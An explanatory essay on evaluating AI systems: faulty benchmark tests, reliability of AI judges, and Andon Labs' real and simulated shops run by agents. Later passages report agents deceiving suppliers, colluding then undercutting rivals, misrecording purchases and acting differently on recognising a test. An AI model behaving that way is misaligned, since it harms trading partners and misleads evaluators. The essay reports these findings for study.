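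METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainers and tries again. Better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems the reviewers raised. The reviewers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks and covered only three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The result is best read as a warning that a 60% score on such a benchmark does not mean maintainers would merge 60% of the agent's work.

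Even the human patches, which real maintainers had once merged, passed a second review only 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from the artificial setting or from standards that have changed since. Still, if an evaluator replaced the tests with maintainers' judgments, the same patch could be accepted in one review and rejected in another.

### Faults in the tests

The tests can also be wrong about the part of the task they do cover. OpenAI had recommended that developers move from SWE-bench Verified to a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which also takes its tasks from the history of real projects. Over eight months, the best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes an audit of those tasks and estimates that about 30% are broken.

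An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one by running its tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers looked at each suspicious task. Based on their verdicts, 249 tasks were broken, or 34.1%. Most of the problems were of four kinds.

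| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests insist on a way of writing the code that the task never mentions | Working solutions fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The task leaves out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce | Reasonable solutions fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete solutions pass |
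| Misleading prompt | The task describes the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Solutions that follow the instructions fail |

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true share could be higher. The reviewers also disagreed about details. For example, the engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

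If the engineers are right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so the model with the top score, 80.3%, must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Tasks with low-coverage tests, which let weak solutions through, account for at most 9.4%. The model must have passed at least another 5%, or about 37 tasks, even though their tests were too strict or their instructions incomplete or misleading. The agents' figures put this minimum at 3.6%. Some of these passes may be lucky guesses about what the tests required, and others may come from a model remembering project code it saw in training, so part of a high score may reflect something other than programming skill.

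OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Its explanation for the benchmark's faults applies to most tests that evaluators borrow from working software. Developers wrote those tests to check one change, after agreeing with the maintainers on what it should do. An evaluator who gives the model the original bug report without that discussion, then runs the tests, is checking for requirements that can't be inferred from the report. OpenAI hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks from scratch. Those should have better answer keys, but their tasks will not be ones that anyone needed done.

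### Work that keeps its answer key

If an evaluator throws out every task with a faulty or incomplete key, the remaining grades are reliable, but the tasks are no longer a fair sample of the work. METR had this problem in its study of 18 tasks from its trial of how AI affects developers' productivity. It could use only tasks for which a developer had written good tests, and it notes that such tasks may have been easier to define clearly.

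Let *p* be the share of a job that has an answer key, *a* a model's success rate on that share, and *b* its success rate on the rest. Then

overall success = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If 30% of the job has a key and the model succeeds on 90% of that part, the formula gives an overall success rate of 0.27 + 0.7*b*. A benchmark limited to tasks with a key doesn't measure *b*, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 27% to 97%.

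Training makes the problem worse, because AI companies use the same answer keys to improve their models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and a program that can check millions of answers with little computation is an ideal source. Suppose *b* is 40%, and further training raises *a* from 90% to 100% without affecting *b*. The benchmark score goes up by 10 points, but success on the whole job by only 3.

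Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of its measures, all of which concentrate on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that companies have deliberately targeted these fields and that answers in them are easy to check automatically, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on work with checkable answers, the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

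METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are getting better at designing evaluations, however. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

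These results are weaker evidence than the time horizons. Faisal notes that METR tried only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates. An expert has to grade every attempt at a task without an answer key, which causes both the shortage of data and the selection problem.

### Simulated practice and the real world

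In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) uses the idea of a "sim-to-real gap" to explain the uneven progress. The gap is the difference between a simulation used for training and the world in which a robot has to work. The company Figure trained a robot to walk entirely in simulation, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Training a robot to use a hammer this way is much harder because a hammer, unlike the floor, shifts with every blow, and a small error in simulating the forces can teach the robot a grip that fails in practice.

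Lee argues that programming and mathematics, like walking, can be simulated accurately. A programming language has exact rules, so code that runs in training will run the same way elsewhere, and a proof that Lean accepts is likely to satisfy mathematicians. Most office work, like hammering, is harder to simulate. Office work involves other people, and nobody can simulate their reactions accurately. He therefore doubts that AI will cause the massive disruption to other professions that many people expect in 2027 or 2028.

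The argument fits the navigation example, where fixed road lengths are like the floor, while real traffic reacts to the advice. But it conflates whether a developer can simulate a task with whether anyone can check the result, and either can be true without the other. Weather is hard to simulate well, yet anyone can check tomorrow's forecast by waiting a day. A customer conversation is easy to simulate by having a language model play the customer, but deciding whether the agent handled it well may still take judgement. A company could also train on tasks like this by using a judge's opinion as the reward, though the results would depend on how good the judge is.

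No one has shown that checkability alone explains which tasks models do well. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's records of AI agents at work to test several explanations for why the agents are so much better at some tasks than others, and found little or no support for any of them. The paper attributes much of this to its method and data, but concludes that simple, measurable properties of a task may not describe the pattern well.

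Comparisons with companies' internal work show a large gap between benchmark-based estimates and real performance, but they don't show how much of it, if any, comes from missing answer keys. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with the length of real tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The gap could also arise because employees' tasks depend on knowledge that the model lacks, such as what a team decided last week, or because an extrapolated task length is less certain than a measured one.

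### Do skills spread to tasks without a key?

The selection problem would matter much less if practice on checkable tasks also made models better at everything else, so that *b* in the formula rose along with *a*. This is plausible, since a model that learns to find errors in its own proofs might also find them in its business plans, and a programmer who has solved a thousand problems usually writes code that is clearer as well as more correct.

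Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that models do carry skills over in this way. He says sceptics confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it, and he thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. One of his examples is a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, which models try to score as experts do. If the trend since 2023 continues, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. Another example is a set of realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 could complete none of them in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%.

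These results are strong evidence against the view that models improve only at mathematics and code. They are weaker evidence that skills spread, because the improvement could have come from training on similar tasks with human or AI judges. The examples also come from tasks that somebody found a way to score. For instance, Todd cites a benchmark of "research taste" that measures how little computing power a model's experiments need to reach a given result. This is a clever way to measure part of taste by giving that part an answer key.

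A better test would be to train a model only on checkable tasks, then have people grade its work on tasks without an answer key. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their puzzles, they measured the gain on MMLU-Pro, which also has an answer key, so their experiment can't settle the question.

METR's March 2026 study comes closer in one way, because maintainers and automatic tests graded the same patches. The maintainers' scores rose from older models to newer ones, so the models were getting better at things the tests don't measure. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference is uncertain. It shrinks to about 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counts only models that were the best available at release.

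This is what one would expect if skills learned from tests spread to the rest of a programmer's work, or if Anthropic had trained its models to write tidier code. GPT-5 was competitive on the tests but did substantially worse than Anthropic's models on code quality, so any skills that spread from checkable tasks don't seem to spread equally in every model.

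## Human and AI judges as graders

METR needed maintainers to read patches because no test could determine whether the code was good enough to merge. Assessing many other things people want from AI models, such as tact or good research ideas, also requires a judge to form an opinion of the work. The value of that opinion depends largely on what the judge has to know to form it.

### Four ways to ask for a verdict

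*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes this question in a test of business knowledge. On April 1, 2023, Abigail leases some telephones for two years. She pays $3,000 at once, $9,000 after a year and $9,000 after two years. How does the lease affect her accounts for 2023?

The reference answer spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years, which gives $10,500 a year and $7,875 for the nine months in 2023. Abigail has paid only $3,000 of this, so she also records the remaining $4,875 as owed. A reply that books the $3,000 payment as the whole expense would be wrong but could sound reasonable. An evaluator can ask a judge about such a reply in four ways.

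| Form | Example | What the judge has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | How good is this reply, from 1 to 10? | The accounting rule, and what separates a 6 from a 7 |
| Choice between two replies | Which reply is better? | Enough accounting to see which differences matter |
| List of criteria | Does the reply spread the cost evenly? Does it count nine months? | How to recognise each item |
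| Comparison with a reference | Does the reply agree with $7,875 and $4,875? | Whether two answers mean the same thing |

The last two forms leave the judge less to work out because someone else has already decided what a good answer should contain. That person can also make mistakes, and a list of criteria gives no credit for strengths its writer didn't think of. Choosing between two replies doesn't require a fixed scale, but it produces a winner even when both are useless.

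*JudgmentBench* (2026), a Snorkel AI project with Stanford Law School and the legal AI company Harvey, had practising lawyers grade the same work using two of these forms. The researchers used language models to produce answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers scored answers against lists of criteria and also picked the better answer in pairs. The researchers measured how well each method recovered the intended order, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Pairwise choices averaged 0.908 and criteria scores only 0.150, and the choices took less than half as long. AI graders showed the same pattern.

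This result suggests that a detailed marking scheme isn't necessarily more reliable than a gut preference. But the test measured only whether the lawyers could rank answers, the task for which choosing between answers works best. A law firm also needs to know whether the top answer is good enough to send to a client, which a ranking doesn't show.

### What a judge's errors do to a score

Suppose for now that every answer is either good or bad. Let *t* be the true share of good answers, *g* the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of bad answers that the judge accepts. Then

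observed pass rate = *t* × *g* + (1 − *t*) × *b*.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If *t* is the true share of good answers, the judge accepts a share of 0.9*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*), or 0.2 + 0.7*t*. An observed acceptance rate of 55% therefore means that 50% of the answers are good. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 45 of the 50 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones.

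A model that never succeeds would score 20% with this judge, and one that always succeeds would score 90%. Differences between models shrink to 70% of their true size, so true success rates of 50% and 60% become scores of 55% and 62%. An evaluator needs roughly twice as many answers to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

A judge's errors don't change the order of the models if it makes them at the same rates for every model, but if the rates differ, a worse model can score higher than a better one.

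| Model | True rate | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Q | 50% | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |

Q might simply write more persuasive mistakes. In that case, collecting more answers would only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong ranking.

In principle, an evaluator can undo the errors by rearranging the formula:

*t* = (observed rate − *b*) / (*g* − *b*).

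This requires estimates of *g* and *b*, which usually come from experts who regrade a sample. Suppose they find 100 bad answers, 20 of which the judge had accepted. The judge's long-run rate of accepting bad answers, *b*, could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%. If *g* is exactly 90%, an observed rate of 55% then means a true rate between 44% and 55%. The estimates also apply only to answers like those in the sample, because judges' error rates can vary a lot between kinds of answers.

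### Judges that cannot answer the question

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether an AI judge can recognise a correct answer to a question it would get wrong itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for those 40, and the researchers corrected 15 that were wrong or rested on faulty reasoning.

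Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each reply. Five of the models then acted as judges. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two graders would agree half the time by chance but in fact agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The results for GPT-4o depended heavily on the information the judge had.

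| GPT-4o's task as judge | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies, on questions it had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Choose between two replies, on questions it had got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Grade one reply, on questions it had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Grade one reply, on questions it had got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

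Without a reference, GPT-4o judged answers fairly well when it could answer the question itself, but poorly when it couldn't. Using its own wrong answers as references didn't help. With a human-written reference, it judged well even on questions it had got wrong. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with such a reference than GPT-4o could without one.

The judges also marked their own wrong answers as correct more often than other models' wrong answers, which can produce a ranking like the one of P and Q. Human-written references reduced this bias.

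People can check some model-written references instead of writing every reference themselves. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average κ was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had confirmed them. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references, so an unchecked reference can be worse than none.

All the models in this study date from 2024, and current ones would probably answer more of the questions. The problem remains, though, because evaluators now use harder questions to tell strong models apart, and a judge is least likely to know the answers to those. The figures may also make the judges look slightly better than they are, because the researchers left out the 14% of replies on which the human graders reached no clear verdict.

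### Asking only whether two answers match

A judge can need to know less when a benchmark asks it only one narrow question. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 23,777 riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from a website where people set challenges for one another. The person who posts a puzzle nearly always knows the solution already and marks the reply that gets it right, so each puzzle has an accepted answer.

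A program first compares the model's final answer with a short reference answer, ignoring differences in form, such as "forty-two" versus "42". If they don't match, an AI judge decides whether they mean the same thing. The judge sees the puzzle and the reference answer, but is told not to solve the puzzle or grade the reasoning. It must also reject a reply that hedges between several answers.

Scores still depend heavily on the judge. Depending on the model, exact matching found only 45% to 60% of the answers that the benchmark counted as correct. On a set of 255 puzzles, nine models scored between 16.9% and 42.8% by exact matching alone, and between 28.3% and 74.8% with the judge. Exact matching alone would have marked down many models for their phrasing.

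Sharma and colleagues had three AI judges from two companies grade the same answers. The judges agreed on 95% to 97% of verdicts, and swapping one for another changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points. No judge favoured models from its own company. These results are much better than one would expect from judges grading finance questions without a reference, though agreement among AI judges can't reveal a mistake they all make.

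Getting the reference right mattered about as much as choosing the judge. The researchers' first program took the first hidden passage of the accepted reply as the solution, since people on the site hide their solutions to avoid spoiling the puzzle. For one puzzle, it extracted "B and A in a Bacon cipher", which was a step in the reasoning, and missed the solution, TRON, three passages later. A person checked 50 puzzles and found that the program had extracted the wrong reference for five. For the puzzles in the main tests, the researchers used a language model to extract the references instead. The person confirmed its references for 46 of the same 50 puzzles, corrected two and couldn't verify the other two.

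Narrowing the question also makes the judge reject some good answers, because it compares each reply with a single reference. One of the researchers, who knows the site well, estimates that about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid solution.

### Marking real students' work

Evaluators often test AI judges on answers written by other AI models, because such answers are easy to produce. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked in *RealMath-Eval* whether the results also hold for answers written by people. They took 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. For comparison, they had AI models of varying ability write 224 answers to the same problems in the role of a student. Experts marked both sets in the same way.

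Four AI judges then marked every answer. They had the problem, a reference solution and a list of the marks for each step, so they did not have to solve the problem unaided.

| Judge | Same mark as the experts: AI answers | Same mark as the experts: students | Off by 2 marks or more: AI answers | Off by 2 marks or more: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
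| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Every judge did worse on the students' work, and Gemini 3 Pro made more than twice as many serious errors. The marking scheme wasn't the cause, since a second person who marked 50 of the students' answers without seeing the first marks gave the same mark 82% of the time and never differed by two or more.

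Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini's grades differed most from the experts'. In 26, the grades differed over how serious a mistake was, and Gemini often gave partial credit for reasoning that was missing from the answer. In another 20, Gemini's grading was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or an unusual layout.

Their explanation is that AI models make fairly similar mistakes, while students' mistakes are more varied and less predictable. Rewriting the answers in a different style did not close the gap. The students' handwriting may also have contributed, since software had to transcribe it before the judges could read the answers.

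Either way, a company using an AI judge to monitor a tutoring app would have underestimated serious marking errors if it had checked Gemini 3 Pro only on imitation students. It would have expected them in about one answer in eight, but they would have occurred in more than one in four.

### A convincing account of work not done

Judges can also fail because nobody shows them the evidence. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tested an AI agent in a simulated company with 60 days of messages, support tickets and documents. One question was whether anybody had created a certain kind of page on the company's wiki on March 2, 2026. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and replied that there was no such page, citing a meeting and another document.

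Flynt gave the question and the agent's reply to two AI judges, Kimi K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5. They scored the reply 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. Kimi praised the agent for checking all the wiki activity on that date, which the agent hadn't done.

Flynt's own program grades from the simulation's records instead of an opinion. It scored the answer 0 because the page existed, and scored the agent's search 0.273 because the search had missed the document that mattered. For questions about whether something is absent, the search counts for 70%, so the combined score was 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273, or 0.191.

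Flynt concludes that judges can't detect this kind of failure, but the example supports only the weaker claim that they can't detect it from the agent's own account. A human expert who saw only the same two paragraphs might well have believed them too, and Flynt didn't report how the judges would have done with the agent's search log. This is also a single example, and an ordinary answer key would have caught the false reply.

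An agent is harder to grade when it correctly says "there is no such page" without having looked. An answer key would pass it, and so would a judge who reads only the reply. Flynt's program would give it a lower score, because a person has already confirmed a list of places the agent should search. Where such a list exists, a program can check the agent's work more reliably than a judge can. But Flynt's program does not grade style, persuasion or creativity, so it can replace a judge for only part of most jobs.

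### When experts disagree

The formula for judge errors assumed that each answer is truly good or bad. For some work, experts barely agree on which answers are good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

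Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, which is about chance. After the discussions, they agreed with 68% of the preferences that the researcher felt strongly confident about. The benchmark uses only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a strongly confident researcher had also scored the two at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of those choices.

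The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the pairs, and nearly all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they had been told not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. A judge that scores so far below chance is probably applying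 a different standard from the researchers' rather than guessing.

The researchers' own agreement limits what any model could score. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that two researchers each find it with probability *q*, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.77,

which gives a *q* of about 0.87. A model that always picked the better proposal would then score 87%, and lose the rest for disagreeing with mistaken labels.

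The experts may also have had too little time, since they had 90 minutes before the discussions to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Low agreement with such quick judgements is weak evidence that a model has bad taste.

Not all of the disagreement was error. Recordings of the discussions showed that some researchers had misread a proposal, while others disagreed about how well a technique would work. Discussion can correct a misreading, but a disagreement about a technique may reflect different experience or a different idea of what research is for. A benchmark that keeps only the pairs on which experts agree loses that information.

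An evaluator can find out why judges disagree by asking them to grade the same work again a few weeks later. If the judges contradict their own earlier grades, the grades are noisy, and averaging several of them will help. If each judge gives the same grades as before but the judges still differ from one another, they have different standards. An average would then match no judge's standard, and it would be more useful to report a separate score for each one, so that a company could choose the standard closest to what its customers want.

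### Comparing AI work with a professional's

The best argument for using judges is that they can notice things nobody thought to test for, since no list of criteria could cover every possible fault. For example, a client watching a finished animation can see at once that the character's hand passes through the table, even if the brief never mentioned hands.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, relies on this ability. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that someone had paid a professional to do, and people judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The professional's work sets only the standard of quality, so the agent's version can look completely different and still pass. At launch, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

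Judge errors matter most when success is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the judges accept 90% of the work that deserves to pass and 2% of the work that doesn't. The formula then turns the early score of 2.5% into a true rate of about 0.6%, so four out of five passes would have been mistakes. If a later agent scored 40%, the true rate would be 43.2%, a proportionally much smaller correction. Under these assumptions, the scores would understate how much agents had improved.

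An agent exactly as skilled as the professionals would not score 100%, because it would sometimes do the weaker job. It would pass about half the time if the judges always saw a difference in quality, and more often if they allowed ties. To measure how a professional would score, an evaluator could hire a second professional for some of the projects and mix their work in with the agents'. METR did something similar with its human patches, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them.

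## Real-world outcomes as grades

To give an outcome grade, an evaluator records what happened after someone used the answer and applies a rule chosen beforehand, without asking for anyone's opinion of it. For example, a client who orders an animation to sell shoes can see at once whether it looks professional, but has to wait to find out whether it sells any. A marketing expert who predicts that it will sell shoes is acting as a judge, even if the prediction comes true.

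Real work doesn't always produce an outcome that can serve as a grade. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI and found that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Even with real tasks, deciding whether work meets such a standard takes judgement.

### Forecasts, profits, clicks and merged code

| Event | What the record settles | What it leaves open |
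|---|---|---|
| A model forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and it rains | It rained | Whether 70% was the right probability |
| A shop makes $200 in March | The profit, under stated accounting rules | Whether the manager or the weather earned it |
| A user clicks on a recommended article | The user clicked | Whether they were glad to have read it |
| A maintainer merges a code change | The maintainer accepted it | Whether it works well for the software's users |

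The forecast is the easiest to grade because the weather doesn't depend on who predicted it, so the result from one day can be used to grade fifty models. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A single day gives little evidence about whether 70% was a better forecast than 90%, but an average over hundreds of days can give much more.

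A merge records a maintainer's opinion of the code, not an outcome, and the maintainers in METR's study often rejected patches that their projects had once merged. An outcome grade would be based on whether the bug came back within six months.

### A vending machine in software

The company Andon Labs has tested AI agents in both simulated and real shops, which makes its work unusually useful for comparing the two. It started with Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. According to The Decoder, the agent in the original version starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets the prices. A language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies. Formulas determine how much customers buy based on the price, weather, season and day of the week.

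The final balance is an exact measurement of a synthetic environment, a test world whose rules the evaluator built. It isn't an outcome grade in the sense used here, because no real customer bought a drink. It isn't a provable answer key either, because nobody has proved what the highest possible balance is.

Early results looked promising. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the same task.

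### Claude's shop at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payments. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and also played the wholesaler, which Claude didn't know. The shop was therefore partly a simulation, although the customers and their money were real.

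The shop lost money. In the simulation, customers could respond to a price only by buying more or less, but Anthropic's employees could also argue, and they talked Claude into discount codes, price cuts and free goods. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then asked for metal cubes too. Claude quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

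Anthropic staff got a 25% discount and made up about 99% of the customers. When an employee questioned the discount, Claude announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told PYMNTS that the results differed from the simulation mainly because human customers could interact with the agent.

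The same problem appeared in the seven real vending machines covered by Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which had more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in. During one agent's "happy hour", a customer bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then paid the $1,000 out of the credit. Another customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent later asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled happy-hour orders, so the size of the loss depends partly on when it is measured.

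These customers weren't typical either. They worked at AI companies and similar firms, and on most days several of them tried to trick each agent. Andon Labs accepts that this sacrifices some realism. A machine in a hospital lobby would probably get fewer trick requests, such as asking for a one-dollar truck, so testing with real customers doesn't guarantee that the results apply elsewhere.

Later phases went better, but the reason is unclear. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) explains that the second phase introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new agent roles at the same time. An agent in a newspaper's offices, with a second agent as its chief executive, started with $1,000 and spent until it went broke. Futurism reports that its purchases included a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

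By June 2026 Petersson doubted that people could run a vending machine much better than AI. But *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a trial with about 25 journalists in which an agent lost track of orders. It recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, then ordered everything the night before the deadline.

### Putting real problems into the simulation

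Andon Labs used its experience with real vending machines to design a harder simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or try to switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, and trusted suppliers go out of business. Unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs.

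In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times the best score. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Petersson's view that people could do little better, although he was talking about a real machine and the $63,000 is not a measured result.

The changes mostly concern suppliers. Apart from the refund demands, customers still buy based on factors such as price, season and weather. They don't start a craze for metal cubes or share discount codes, so the simulation leaves out much of what Petersson considered the main difference.

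The balance also doesn't show how an agent earned the money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up past prices to strengthen its position, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. In a version where agents compete, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In a real business, lawsuits and lost suppliers might eventually make such conduct costly, but they reduce the score only if the simulation includes them.

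A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the model remembered the benchmark's paper, including how the benchmark sets demand for each product. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that complaints were test questions, and it placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Its low balance may reflect these suspicions, poor business sense or both.

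### A café in Stockholm and a store in San Francisco

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. An agent called Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini, opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April with a $21,000 budget. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported on May 12 that the café had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of goods. Mona had arranged permits and hired staff, but had also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes for a menu that didn't use them. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Spending and sales can give opposite impressions of the same few weeks, especially when a business has just paid its set-up costs.

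Andon Labs later replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) says the café lost 6,000 (he doesn't give the currency) under Gemini and seemed to do better under GPT. His chart leaves out fixed costs, which may explain why the loss looks smaller than the earlier spending figures suggest. He also warns that the two models faced different conditions, because newspaper coverage brought in unusual crowds during Gemini's first weeks.

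Gemini agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. GPT was harder to manipulate, but it also refused to give an influencer a free item in return for advertising to a claimed 17,000 followers. Petersson thought giving it away would have been a good investment, but the promotion never happened, so nobody knows whether it would have paid off.

GPT made a similar mistake about missing evidence when Andon Labs asked it to justify the café's opening hours. It replied that the hours were best because the café had no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time.

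Changing the model hasn't made the café profitable. By November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the AI's running costs equalled or exceeded revenue (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

Andon Labs' store in San Francisco, which a Claude-based agent called Luna manages, was also losing money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found that the store's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September. A clerk at the store said it was almost as if he ran it himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions so that he could keep an eye on the shop floor. The store's balance is therefore a grade for Luna, the clerk, the location and the stock together, and the accounts don't show how much of the result is due to Luna.

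### Replaying a real moment

A café opens for the first time only once, so an incident during the opening can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen again. Petersson calls this the "N equals one problem." To address it, Andon Labs copies a real business, including the agent's messages and history, and continues the copy as a simulation.

Gemini was running one of Andon Labs's radio stations when it played a song closely associated with Nazi marches because a listener had asked for it. The company then gave copies of the station to four models and repeated the request 25 times with each. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash played it about half the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

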